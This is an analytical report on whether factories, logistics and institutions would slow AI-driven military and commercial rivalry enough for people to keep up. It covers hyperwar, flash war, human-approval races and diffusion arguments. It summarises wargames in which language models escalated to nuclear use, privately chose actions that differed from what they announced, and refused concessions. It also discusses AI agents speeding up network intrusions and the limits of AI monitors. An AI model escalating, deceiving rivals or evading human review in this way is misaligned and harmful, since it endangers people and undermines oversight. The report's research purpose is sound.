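# Whether physical and industrial bottlenecks slow AI rivalry to a pace humans can follow

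## What it means for AI rivalry to outpace people

AI rivalry is competition or conflict in which AI systems choose many of the moves, whether for a firm, for a state or for ends of their own. Some of these moves would be much faster than others. In 2025 an intruder moved from one computer to another on the same network in 27 seconds, the fastest case that the security company CrowdStrike (2026) had seen. *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, estimates that replacing the Tomahawk cruise missiles the United States fired at Iran in 2026 will take three years or more. The intrusion was too fast for people to meet and decide on a response, while replacing the missiles will take longer than the two-year term of a Congress. The dispute is over whether slow processes such as missile production would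 hold back an AI rivalry enough for people to keep up with it.

This report uses "AI rivalry" broadly, to cover both conflict and ordinary competition, such as two firms whose software trades against each other. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) defines conflict as agents with different goals failing to cooperate, and distinguishes it from miscoordination, where agents share a goal and fail anyway. Rivalry does not require that any AI system has escaped its owner's control. As Hammond and colleagues point out, systems that faithfully serve different owners can still come into conflict if the owners' interests diverge. When they wrote, groups of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) were already trading million-dollar assets and recommending actions to commanders in battle, though such groups were still fairly rare.

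The rivals also don't have to be great powers. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) argues that smaller wars, especially proxy wars and regional wars with several sides, would bring more AI systems into contact with one another when time is short and the stakes are high. Some failures would then arise only when two models interact, and even an attentive human overseer might miss them.

A rivalry runs at machine speed when computers set the pace and no person can review one move before the next. Lawyers have already encountered a mild form of this problem. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), AI agents act too fast and too often for the legally responsible human to supervise them. Supervision is difficult even with one person and one agent, and the problem becomes acute when a few people are responsible for many agents. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that close oversight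 costs money and takes away some of the autonomy that made the agents worth using.

### The parts of a move

Any move has a decision time, from noticing a situation to choosing a response, and an execution time, from that choice until the move takes effect. It also needs preparation, such as finding a flaw in a network, building a missile or training a crew. The effect may arrive all at once or build up over weeks.

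Preparation is hard to account for because it can come before or after a side makes its choice. If it comes after, all of it adds to the execution time. A side that prepares in advance can execute its choice quickly, and its rival may not have been counting the months of preparation.

When criminals hack a network, one group often breaks in and hands its access to a second group, which does the damage. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), the yearly report of the security firm Mandiant, gives the median time to that hand-off as more than eight hours in 2022 and 22 seconds in 2025. The time fell mainly because the first group now increasingly installs the second group's preferred tools during the original infection, so everything is in place when the second group arrives. Kutscher does not regard 2025 as a year in which AI directly caused breaches, so speed alone is weak evidence that a machine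 was making the decisions.

### The test for outrunning an institution

A move outruns an institution when its harm becomes hard to undo before the institution can notice, decide and act. Write $T_h$ for the time from the start of the move until the harm is hard to undo, and $T_n$, $T_d$ and $T_a$ for the times the institution needs to notice, to decide and to act. The move outruns the institution if

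$$T_h < T_n + T_d + T_a.$$

The left side describes the move, and the right side whoever has to respond to it. The same move can be too fast for a parliament to respond to but not for an engineer on the night shift.

Nuclear engineers have long asked whether reactor operators, too, can act in time. Prošek, Mavko and Čepin (2009), in *Estimation of Operator Action Time Windows by RELAP5/MOD3.3*, simulated accidents in a pressurized water reactor, such as a loss of coolant, to find how late an operator could step in and still prevent damage to the core. In the cases they studied, this time window was longer than the operator's action takes, and the difference was the operator's margin.

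The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a more general method, set out in the NRC's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*. Its staff divide a human response into detecting, understanding, deciding, executing and coordinating between teams. They then estimate two probabilities. $P_t$ is the chance that the time required exceeds the time available, and $P_c$ is the chance that people get the response wrong although they had time for it. The overall chance of failure is

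$$P = 1 - (1 - P_c)(1 - P_t).$$

If an institution has a one in ten chance of running out of time and a one in five chance of blundering even with enough time, its response fails 28% of the time. The bare inequality leaves this out. All the times in it are uncertain, so whether an institution can respond to a move in time is usually a matter of odds, and an institution with plenty of time can still waste it. These odds are hard to estimate even for nuclear reactors, which are far better understood than a contest between AI systems. The NRC has paid a national laboratory to study ways of estimating $P_t$, the chance of running out of time.

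It is easy to forget $T_n$, the time an institution takes to notice. Mandiant's investigators found that intruders had typically been inside a network for 14 days before anyone detected them. For espionage and for North Koreans who had been hired as IT staff under false pretenses, the median was 122 days. A spy working at a human pace can therefore outrun an institution that is slow to notice, while thousands of automated trades a second do not outrun an exchange that can cancel them the next morning. Machine speed makes outrunning more likely, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient.

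One remedy is to have AI agents watch other AI agents, which could cut $T_n$ to almost nothing. *Law at the Speed of AI* cautions against relying on this because the watchers can fail in the same ways as the agents they watch, and because spotting a problem does not prevent it. Monitoring alone would not shorten $T_d$ or $T_a$.

### Why reversibility matters as much as speed

The test measures the time until the harm becomes hard to undo, which can be long after the move takes effect. If an automated system wrongly freezes a bank account, the effect is immediate but a clerk can reverse most of it next week, whereas nobody can undo the explosion if the system launches a missile. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) draws this contrast between markets and autonomous weapons. Interacting programs can set off a feedback loop in either, but a market crash affects only money, while the weapons could escalate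 the violence before humans intervened. That is roughly right, though a crash can also do lasting harm, since a firm that goes bankrupt does not come back when prices recover.

Attackers can also make damage harder to reverse. Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that its operators can demand payment, and for a long time victims could recover if they had a good backup. Kutscher reports that during 2025 ransomware groups systematically targeted backups, along with the systems that manage user identities and virtual machines. The victim then has to pay or rebuild. This can cut $T_h$ from weeks to minutes, even if the encryption runs no faster than before.

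Defenders would like to counter this with emergency off-switches and rollbacks that restore an earlier state. According to *Regulating AI Agents*, such tools might not be effective against AI agents. Some harms cannot be rolled back even in principle. For example, once a rival has copied a secret design, deleting one copy does not make the design secret again.

### When faster thinking helps

The economist Benjamin Jones opens a paper on AI and the pace of research by quoting a question: how much does being smarter help with a task, and on what timescale? For the timescale there is a simple formula, which computer engineers know as Amdahl's law. Suppose deciding takes up a share $p$ of the total time of an operation, and an AI system does the deciding $s$ times as fast. The remaining share, $1 - p$, takes as long as it ever did, while the deciding shrinks to $p/s$. The whole operation therefore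 speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}.$$

However large $s$ becomes, the speed-up never exceeds $1/(1-p)$.

If a 30-day operation consists of two days of deciding and 28 days of moving fuel, people and equipment, $p$ is 2/30, and instant decisions would shorten it to 28 days, a saving of about 7%. In a 20-hour network intrusion, by contrast, the intruder might spend 19 hours, or 95% of the time, reading screens and working out what to try next. Instant decisions would then shorten the intrusion to one hour, a speed-up of at most twentyfold.

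| Deciding becomes | 30-day operation, 2 days of deciding | 20-hour operation, 19 hours of deciding |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times faster | 28.2 days | 2.9 hours |
| 100 times faster | 28.02 days | 1.19 hours |
| instant | 28 days | 1 hour |

Going from a tenfold improvement to an infinite one saves less than five hours in the 30-day case but nearly triples the speed in the 20-hour case.

Some real operations come close to the second column. Abdullahi (2026), in *AI Agents Breached an Enterprise Network in 10 Hours*, relays a finding by the security group Unit 42 that AI agents helped an attacker do weeks of intrusion work in under ten hours. The exact speed-up is hard to calculate. Doing two 40-hour working weeks in ten hours would be an eightfold speed-up, and doing two calendar weeks in that time would be more than thirtyfold. On either reading, deciding must have taken up most of the original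 time.

The weak point of the formula is $p$. In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, Duraisamy (2025) uses the same arithmetic to suggest that AI could speed up pure mathematics about tenfold, guessing that thinking and routine mathematical labour make up 90% of the bottleneck. He warns that the shares may shift once AI passes some threshold of ability. The LessWrong essay *AI's most important number has never been measured* argues that published estimates of the share of knowledge work that has to stay human come from studies of how people spend their time now, and that none of them measures the minimum the work requires. For example, a headquarters may spend 28 days on logistics because it has always had that long, even if the work could be done in less time.

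Rivals can also choose which operations to run. A side whose AI system decides in seconds has a strong incentive to prefer operations in which deciding used to be the slow part over the 30-day kind. It may also run many operations at once, which the formula does not cover because it describes a single operation of fixed size. Even a saving of 7% can be decisive if both sides are racing for the same bridge.

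### Decision cycles, lead times, and stock and flow

Military writers usually discuss tempo in terms of a decision cycle. The best-known version is the OODA loop of John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, in which each side repeatedly observes, orients, decides and acts. Drawing partly on air combat, Boyd held that the side that completes the loop faster will confuse its opponent, who keeps responding to a situation that has already changed.

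Current AI agents go through this loop very quickly. Columbus (2026), in *AI agents are making breakout time obsolete*, describes an agent that was blocked inside a healthcare organisation's network and switched to a different approach 29 seconds later. Defenders can take much longer, for reasons unrelated to how fast they think. Saxton (2026), in *Three hours from a stolen token to full admin*, a practitioner's account, compares an attacker who needed three hours to go from a stolen login credential to full control with government security teams that need weeks to put a new detection rule into service because a board has to approve the change. At three hours a cycle, an attacker could in theory complete 112 cycles in a fortnight.

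The loop is a simplification, and critics say it is misleading. If an army division needs 12 hours to plan an operation and 24 to carry it out, its loop should last at least 36 hours, but divisions in the 1991 Gulf War reacted much faster. They kept observing while they acted, and they made decisions only occasionally. A short cycle is best read as showing how soon a side can change course, not how long it needs to finish anything.

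How soon something is finished often depends on lead time, the delay between ordering it and having it ready for use. CSIS divides the lead time of a US missile into the wait for a signed contract, the wait from contract to first delivery, and the time to deliver the rest of the batch. For the JASSM, an air-launched cruise missile, CSIS forecasts six months, 36 months and 11 months for these stages. An AI system that settled the contract instantly would cut the 53-month total by six months, or about 11%.

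Production lead times start to slow a war when a side runs out of the weapons it already has. Until then, it can fight as fast as its commanders, or their software, choose targets. After that, it can fire weapons only as fast as factories make them. In the 39-day campaign against Iran, the United States fired more than 1,000 Tomahawks, about 26 a day, while its factories had recently been making fewer than 200 a year, roughly one every two days. According to CSIS's *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions*, this used up about a third of the stock. At the same average rate, the rest would have lasted some eleven weeks more, and new production would have made almost no difference.

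### Three positions

The machine-speed position is that the decisive moves in an AI rivalry would take seconds or minutes, too fast for people to respond. The industrial position is that factories, logistics, energy supply and slow-moving institutions would stretch any serious contest over months or years, however fast the AI systems are. The third position is that these limits are real but temporary, because AI systems will in time speed up industry through feedback loops in which AI builds better AI, like those described in Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025).

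## The case that conflict would run at machine speed

Machine-speed conflict got the name "hyperwar" in 2017, when John Allen, a retired general of the US Marine Corps, and Amir Husain, the head of the AI company SparkCognition, published "On Hyperwar". In the Second World War the word had meant a global war with many theatres. Allen and Husain redefined it as conflict in which human decisions are almost entirely absent from the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), so that each cycle takes almost no time. C4ISRNET's *Emerging hyperwar signals AI-fueled, machine-waged future of conflict* (2017) describes the scenes they imagined, in which swarms of autonomous weapons fight on land, at sea, in the air, in space and over computer networks without waiting for human decisions.

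### Hyperwar

In a book also called *Hyperwar*, Husain and Allen argue that officers can make only so many decisions before they need rest, and that they decide worse when tired. Software does not tire, and an army can copy it onto cheap hardware, so the army could make a practically unlimited number of decisions. People would still give broad instructions, but machines would plan the mission, carry it out and adapt it, making thousands of smaller decisions along the way.

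Their next claim is that machine coordination can help a small force beat a larger one. The small force can win if it is stronger at one place until the enemy can reinforce that place. Its staff must work out how the enemy might resupply, pick targets, and direct the force's movement and fire. If machines do all of this at once for a large group of sensors and weapons, the force can gather, strike and scatter, then repeat the attack somewhere else. But machine speed matters most when the defender can also respond quickly. If reinforcements are six hours away, an attack that takes five seconds is no safer from them than one that takes five hours.

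Husain and Allen add that robots would simplify logistics. Robots need energy and ammunition but no food, clothing or medical evacuation, so a larger share of the force could fight. Only this part of their case deals with execution time, and it is the weakest part, because forces in a fast war soon run out of ammunition.

In 2021, *AI Will Change War* expected automation to minimise human control over most decisions only "eventually", and it urged the United States to adopt safer and more explainable AI systems in the meantime.

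### Intelligentized warfare and the battlefield singularity

Chinese military writers made a similar forecast. In *Battlefield Singularity*, Kania (2017) drew on Chinese-language sources to show that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) expects a shift from today's "informatized" warfare, where the advantage comes from information and networks, to "intelligentized" warfare, where AI is critical to military power. Some PLA thinkers also anticipated a battlefield "singularity", after which human minds cannot keep up with the speed of decisions and combat. Kania judged that the PLA, although probably worried about controlling such systems, might be less reluctant than the United States to take people out of the loop.

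The idea has since entered Chinese military doctrine. According to *Codifying intelligentized warfare* (Mayer, 2025), China's National Defense University made intelligentized warfare the dominant model of future conflict in its 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*. In a September 2025 article, the military author Chai Shan called the future of air warfare "ultimately and inevitably intelligentized" (quoted in translation in The Washington Times, 2026).

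Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng of the same university published a more probing article in the army's newspaper, PLA Daily, in January 2025. Hu was the chief designer of the PLA's first large-scale computer wargaming system. The article, as translated by *PLA Daily Translation*, is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches human intelligence. Rong and Hu expect AGI to react far faster than people and to give autonomous weapons the speed and numbers that make attack strong and defence difficult. The weaker side, they write, "may have no opportunity to act at all". They argue that striking first then becomes the best defence, which makes war more likely even if both sides would prefer peace.

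Rong and Hu also see a dilemma in whether commanders should let AGI fire weapons. Withholding that authority would sharply reduce AGI's value as a deterrent, but granting it would let a machine decide who lives. They conclude that AI must stay under human control, but they don't explain how a side that keeps control would avoid the resulting disadvantage.

These texts show what Chinese officers expect or hope for, which is weaker evidence than a demonstration. NBR's *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* reports that PLA researchers think AI-enabled battlefield command is far off, with problems of reliability, data, talent and political risk to solve first. The doctrine also isn't independent confirmation of hyperwar. According to Kania, careful study of American military projects influenced the PLA's early thinking on AI, so if the Americans were wrong about speed, the PLA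 may have copied their mistake.

### Flash war

Hyperwar is a way of winning, but Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the Pentagon team behind the first American policy on autonomous weapons, worries about an accident. In a "flash war", the automated systems of two sides respond to each other so fast that they escalate in ways people struggle to control. Scharre takes the idea from stock markets, where trading programs have set off sudden crashes. In Foreign Policy (2018), he pointed out that regulators can halt a stock whose price moves too quickly, but battlefields have no such circuit breaker. Nobody has the authority over two armies that an exchange has over its traders.

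Suppose a drone misreads a sensor and fires one shot. The other side's drones have orders to return fire, and each reply takes two seconds and involves twice as many weapons as the one before. After 20 seconds, more than a thousand weapons are firing. Every program has followed its instructions, but an officer who needs a minute to understand the situation and reach a switch is far too late. The numbers are invented, but an exchange that kept doubling would end when the weapons within range ran out.

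Speed is only one way AI could cause escalation. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* lists others, such as a state misjudging the balance of power or defence planners relying on brittle recommendations they cannot inspect. Those errors could build up over weeks of meetings, and a faster off-switch would not help with them.

### Why each side would remove the wait

Scharre does not think that militaries necessarily want to take people out of the loop. As Rodriguez summarises an interview with him, competitive pressure pushes them towards it. The argument has four steps:

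1. In some engagements, the side that acts first wins.
2. A side that waits for a person to approve each action is slower than a rival that does not wait.
3. Each side therefore removes the wait, or does so because it expects the other to.
4. The pace now depends on how the two systems respond to each other, and neither side chose it.

The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* accepts that people add value in planning, intelligence, logistics and most other defence work. It argues for autonomy only in decisions where the difference in speed between attack and defence settles the outcome. In those decisions, an adversary willing to forgo human approval would decide and act faster.

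A small model shows when the pressure is strong enough. Let $v$ be what a side gains, and its rival loses, when it alone removes the wait. Let each removal add a probability $q$ of an accidental escalation that costs both sides $C$. Removing the wait pays for a side, whatever its rival does, if

$$v > qC.$$

If both sides do it, their advantages cancel and each has an expected loss of about $2qC$. With $v = 10$, $q = 2\%$ and $C = 200$, a side's expected results are as follows.

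| | Rival keeps the wait | Rival removes the wait |
|---|---|---|
| This side keeps the wait | 0 | −14 |
| This side removes the wait | +6 | −8 |

Each side does six points better by removing the wait, whatever its rival does, yet both end up at −8 when they could have had 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party makes the choice that is better for it individually and both end up worse off. If an accident means a loss of 600 points instead of 200, $qC$ rises to 12, and each side does better to keep its human approval even if the rival has dropped it. The race is therefore most likely where speed is valuable and accidents look tolerable. It is least likely with nuclear weapons if governments estimate $q$ correctly, but they have little experience on which to base an estimate.

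The first three steps are empirical claims whose truth depends on the kind of fighting. Husain and Allen observe that link delays already make high-speed air combat difficult for remotely piloted drones, which supports the first two steps for dogfights but is little evidence about blockades. By Amdahl's law, the time saved in the second step depends on approval's share of the total. If a drone flies for 40 minutes to reach its target and approval takes one minute, removing approval saves about 2% of the time. But if a missile will hit in 30 seconds and approving a response takes 60, the response comes too late. The third step is a prediction about governments, which may value control more than the model assumes. In the fourth step, the loss of a chosen pace follows almost automatically from the third, but whether the exchange then escalates or dies down is also an empirical question.

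### What wargames and simulated crises found

For *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND, a US research institute, ran a wargame about a conventional crisis. Human players commanded forces that included autonomous systems and could choose how much autonomy to give them. The speed of those systems led to inadvertent escalation. Wong and colleagues also concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding the signals on which deterrence depends, especially signals of de-escalation.

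The players changed the autonomy settings to show resolve, a purpose the four-step argument leaves out. Handing control to machines makes it harder for a side to back down, which may make its threats more believable. Governments could therefore remove the wait even where doing so brings no advantage in combat. But this was one exploratory game, and any game about future weapons depends on its designers' assumptions about how those weapons behave.

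The most detailed recent experiment replaced the human players with language models. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash act as the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents and unauthorised acts, the program occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one and informed only that model.

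At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games and threatened a strategic nuclear attack in 76%. When one model made a nuclear move, its opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

GPT-5.2 was restrained in the nine games without a deadline and lost every match against the other models. In the 12 games with a deadline, it won 75% of its matches, and its typical peak of escalation rose from nuclear posturing to somewhere between a strategic nuclear threat and a final nuclear warning. Payne cautions that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the scenario.

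All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose something less extreme, and the accident rule raised it to the maximum. The LessWrong post *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* objects that Payne's chart counts those two among the model's own actions. The objection to the chart is fair, although Payne explains the accidents in the text. The accidents don't account for the much more frequent use of tactical weapons.

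Results are less uniform in other experiments. For *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models multiple-choice questions about nuclear policy, repeating each question five times, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of their answers. Models gave the same answer in all five runs of a question only 43% of the time, so a single run is a poor guide to what a model would do.

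The length of Payne's games, about 16 turns on average, helps reconcile the two sets of results. If turns were independent, a model with a one in ten chance of picking a nuclear option on each turn would pick one at least once in 16 turns about 81% of the time. Turns aren't independent, since each side responds to the other's moves, but a long contest gives even a fairly restrained system many chances to escalate.

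It is doubtful how far any of this applies to people. Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that such games produce data about language models and very little about human crises. They suspect that the models escalate partly because the published literature on nuclear strategy covers threats and resolve much more than accepting defeat. An earlier study, *Human vs. Machine* (2024), compared simulated players with 107 national security experts in a fictional US–China crisis. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, it found that the models can be more aggressive than the experts and that the models' responses change with the scenario.

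Payne's design has a more basic limitation for studying tempo, which is that a turn has no length in hours. Both sides move simultaneously, so a model gets no advantage from deciding sooner and can never act twice while its opponent is still deciding. Even deadlines are set as a number of moves. The games also have no human approval step that could be removed and no factory production that could slow either side. They are evidence that some AI systems escalate when nobody restrains them, which bears on the fourth step of the argument, but they don't test the first three.

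### Winning engagements, and making mistakes faster

Critics of the machine-speed position point out that an army can win engagements and still lose the war. Jon Lindsay, in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), complains that futurists worry about "the weapons of tomorrow in the wars of today". Automation may coincide with political and organisational changes that could matter more than how the machines behave in familiar battles. Johnson, in a 2022 article on automating the OODA loop, emphasises Boyd's second step, orientation, in which a commander draws on perception, emotion and rules of thumb to make sense of a new and confusing situation. A side that misunderstands the situation gains little by completing the loop faster.

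Husain and Allen answer the first point by arguing that a small force can neutralise a much larger one and break its morale if it can repeat its perfectly timed attacks. Rong and Hu go further and ask whether a simulation could settle a war before it begins. Husain and Allen's reply is plausible where a few engagements can settle the issue being fought over, such as whether a fleet reaches a strait. It is much less plausible where the aim is to hold a country or outlast an enemy. Even then, the attacks could continue only until the weapons ran out.

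The other common objection is that faster cycles also produce faster mistakes. Scharre often asks what an AI system would have done in the place of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer whose computers reported five incoming American missiles in 1983. Petrov reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles and correctly treated the report as a false alarm. An automatic response could have left no time for that reasoning.

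Defenders of automation reply that people make mistakes too, especially when exhausted, and that in some cases there is no time to pause anyway. Rong and Hu accept that AGI would make fewer errors than people at the practical level, but they fear that its accuracy would make commanders overconfident and tempt them into desperate gambles. PLA Daily has since warned, according to the South China Morning Post, that AI models' tendency to agree with users, even when the users are plainly wrong, could make command decisions worse.

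The objection about fast mistakes weakens the case for hyperwar as a strategy much more than it weakens the forecast that conflict will run at machine speed. Fast mistakes are what start a flash war, and a government that knows this can still automate if it thinks waiting is riskier. To rebut the forecast, critics would have to show that governments will consider the mistakes too dangerous and accept the delay instead of automating.

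### What governments have committed to

Jensen and colleagues count seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but Israel and North Korea, that have publicly promised in some form to keep people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The seven include the United States and China. These promises do not stop AI from shaping the advice that leaders receive. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," Payne told Axios, adding that strategists already use such models for decision support. A leader who takes ten minutes to choose among options that software prepared in ten seconds is still deciding at a human pace, but may have less time to question the options.

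The commitments on conventional weapons are looser. The 2023 revision of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons calls for systems that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each shot.

China's public position sounds stricter. According to The Week's *Chinese military afraid of AI missteps* (2025), a PLA Daily article published on New Year's Eve 2024 held that AI must remain a tool guided by human judgment and cannot replace human decision-makers. But a newspaper article does not bind commanders, and in April 2026 the same newspaper urged the PLA to integrate AI faster, as Liu reported in the South China Morning Post. It called the war on Iran, in which US forces used the Maven targeting system, a "turning point" for AI-driven warfare.

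## The case that factories, logistics and institutions set the pace

Unlike the machine-speed position, which is mostly about how quickly decisions are made, the industrial position is about how long they take to carry out. A choice has little effect until people reorganise their work around it or a factory delivers the goods it requires. The fullest statement of this view is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did.

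### From invention to diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a laboratory result to a changed society into stages, each with its own speed limit. The examples in this table come from Narayanan's slides for a World Bank talk.

| Stage | Example | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|
| Invention of new methods | Large language models | Computing power, cost, and researchers crowding around popular ideas |
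| Innovation (turning methods into products) | An AI code editor | Products must work reliably in real use, and much of the knowledge they need is unwritten |
| Early adoption | Individuals creating simple apps with AI | People need time to change their habits and learn to avoid the risks |
| Diffusion and adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Organisations, laws and professional rules have to change, often together |

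The stages form a loop, because inventors and product designers learn from what happens when people use their work. The loop runs very fast when a computer can simulate that use. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human after a few hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars improve in a similar way. Better software can drive in harder conditions, and the data from those drives improves the software further. But this process took more than two decades, because developers could not safely make each round of driving much bigger than the last.

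AI spreads most slowly in safety-critical uses because errors can do serious harm and testers cannot foresee every condition a complex model will meet. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a tool made by the company Epic to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of the cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. They argue that diffusion in such fields lags decades behind innovation.

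They do not think the speed of invention matters much to this argument, because benefits and harms come mainly from AI that people have put to use. Even if new methods arrived arbitrarily fast, the later stages would delay their effects.

### The comparison with electric factories

Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is the electrification of factories, which the economic historian Paul David studied. In 1899, nearly two decades after the first central generating stations opened, electric motors provided less than 5% of the mechanical drive in American factories. According to *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats*, a summary of David's work, factory electrification took about forty years to reach the halfway mark. Productivity growth then accelerated by five percentage points in the decade from 1919.

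Inertia was part of the reason, but factory owners also found that electrification alone did not make their factories much more efficient. The gains came after they redesigned whole factories around production lines, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained people. Industries had to find the best arrangement by experiment, and even an owner in 1890 with unlimited money and no regulator could not have skipped that step.

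The comparison has two weaknesses. First, the delay may be getting shorter. An article in the International Monetary Fund's magazine (IMF, 2025) points out that computing and communications raised productivity faster and by more than steam power did in its early years. It concludes that societies have become better at exploiting new technology.

The other is that AI may need less redesign. Steve Newman's *Lab vs. Life* (2025), an analysis of the essay, suggests that AI might adapt itself to a job, whereas employers had to restructure jobs around earlier technologies. An agent that can use existing manuals and software does not need a new building. But if the comparison holds, an agent added to an unchanged workplace may bring only modest gains, as the first motors did.

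### The 2026 update

The 2025 essay raised doubts about the pace of AI research itself, partly because one design, the transformer, had dominated for so long. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly. They still predict that the pace of social change will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on progress in capabilities. This concession does little to weaken the original argument, which never depended on AI research being slow.

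Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. Kapoor and colleagues criticise people who end the analysis there, and want to know whether drug testing could become faster, for instance through computer simulation or reformed regulators.

A slow procedure is a less dependable brake on rivalry if governments can change it. A government that can reform a procedure in peacetime to speed up cures can also waive it for weapons in a crisis. The pace would then depend partly on how badly the government wanted speed, and rivalry makes governments want it more.

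Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between how well AI does on tasks with easily verified answers and how well it does on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. If the gap lasts, AI rivals would speed up more at hacking, where a program can check at once whether it has broken into a computer, than at running a military campaign, where a general has no such test of whether it is working.

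### Why war is harder to automate than commerce

Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis, saying that it involves classified capabilities and has its own dynamics. Jon Lindsay's *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* reaches a similar conclusion through a military argument. Lindsay treats today's AI as a tool for easy prediction, which means filling in missing information from data. Prediction depends on good data and on human judgement about which outcomes are better, and both become more valuable as prediction gets easier. For example, deciding whether to carry an umbrella takes both a forecast of the chance of rain and a judgement about how much one minds getting wet.

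Companies can often supply both data and clear goals. A ride-hailing firm has standardised maps, records of past trips and a settled idea of what it wants. In war, data are scarce because wars are rare, differ from one another and involve enemies who deceive. Officers, politicians and allies also disagree with one another about goals, as enemies do.

Lindsay assesses war against eight conditions that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell proposed for tasks that suit machine learning. War comes closest to meeting the condition that errors be tolerable, since commanders accept some mistakes, though far fewer in nuclear operations or a hostage rescue. It does badly on most of the others, such as clear feedback and large sets of examples. Another condition is that what a system learns should not change rapidly, so if AI makes war faster, it also makes war harder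 for AI to learn.

He also revives a dispute from the 1980s over the Strategic Defense Initiative, an American plan to shoot down ballistic missiles automatically because people would be too slow. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from an advisory panel, arguing that nobody could know what the enemy's missiles and decoys would be like before the battle, or test the software realistically. He wrote that military software became reliable only because programmers kept repairing it in the field, and that a war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for repairs. Parnas's argument is a good reason to expect machine-speed weapons to work badly, but a weaker reason to expect governments not to use them.

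Lindsay concludes that armies which rely more on AI will also rely more on people to maintain the data, repair the systems and decide what to predict. He expects automation to do best in logistics, administration and other routine work. Opponents would corrupt the data or fight in settings the systems were not trained for. They might also attack civilians or prolong the war to test how much the other side will endure. On this account war stays slow, and decisive automated engagements could therefore lead to longer wars with more civilian suffering.

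Lindsay's argument about data has held up less well than his argument about judgement. He was writing in 2023 about systems that learn a task from many examples, and he dismissed artificial general intelligence as science fiction. General-purpose models can now attempt tasks for which nobody has assembled examples. They still cannot settle what a country should be fighting for, so an army with such models would need as much political judgement as before. An AI system pursuing its own goals would have no parliament or allies to consult about them, but it would still face an enemy that hides, lies and adapts.

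### Three reasons for slowness

People who argue that industry sets the pace often conflate three claims: that physical processes take time, that organisations adopt slowly, and that some knowledge comes only from trial in the real world. Electrification involved all three, since owners had to build new factories, retrain people and discover what worked. A rival that needs nobody's permission, such as an AI system that has escaped its owner's control or a government that ignores its own rules, could avoid some of the organisational delay but would still face the other two constraints.

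A rival that ignores the law faces the same physical delays as anyone else. If it lacked computing power, it would have to wait a long time for new data centres and chip factories to be built. But these delays don't affect moves that need only existing stocks, and a rival that breaks into other people's computers can use those too.

Slow adoption hardly constrains an AI rival, which has no staff to retrain, no licence to lose and no fear of lawsuits. Suppliers, ports or power companies that move at their usual pace may still slow it down. A large group of AI agents would also have to divide up work and settle conflicting instructions, much as a human organisation does. Farrell and Shalizi (2026) argue in *AI as Social Technology* that even artificial general intelligence does not promise a truly "post-human bureaucracy".

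Learning by trial is the complicated case, because it is slow for two different reasons. Results take time to appear, and people insist on reviewing them before anyone tries something bolder. If learning a skill takes $n$ rounds, each with a wait $d$ for the result and a wait $r$ for review, the total time is

$$T = n(d + r).$$

A rival that needs no permission can cut the approval time per round, $r$, to zero. It can also take bigger risks in each round, which may reduce the number of rounds, $n$, but it still has to wait time $d$ for each round's results. If a drug needs four rounds of testing, each with a year to see the effects and a year for approval, skipping the approvals cuts the total from eight years to four. If a hacking tool needs 100 rounds, each with a result after one minute and a week's wait for a review board, skipping the board cuts the total from nearly two years to 100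 minutes.

These figures are invented, but they show that the claim about trials is strong for medicine, manufacturing and the conduct of a long war, where results arrive slowly, and weak for software, where much of the delay comes from review. A rival can also run many trials at once, though it can't fight the same war repeatedly to compare plans. Failed trials in the open also risk alerting the other side.

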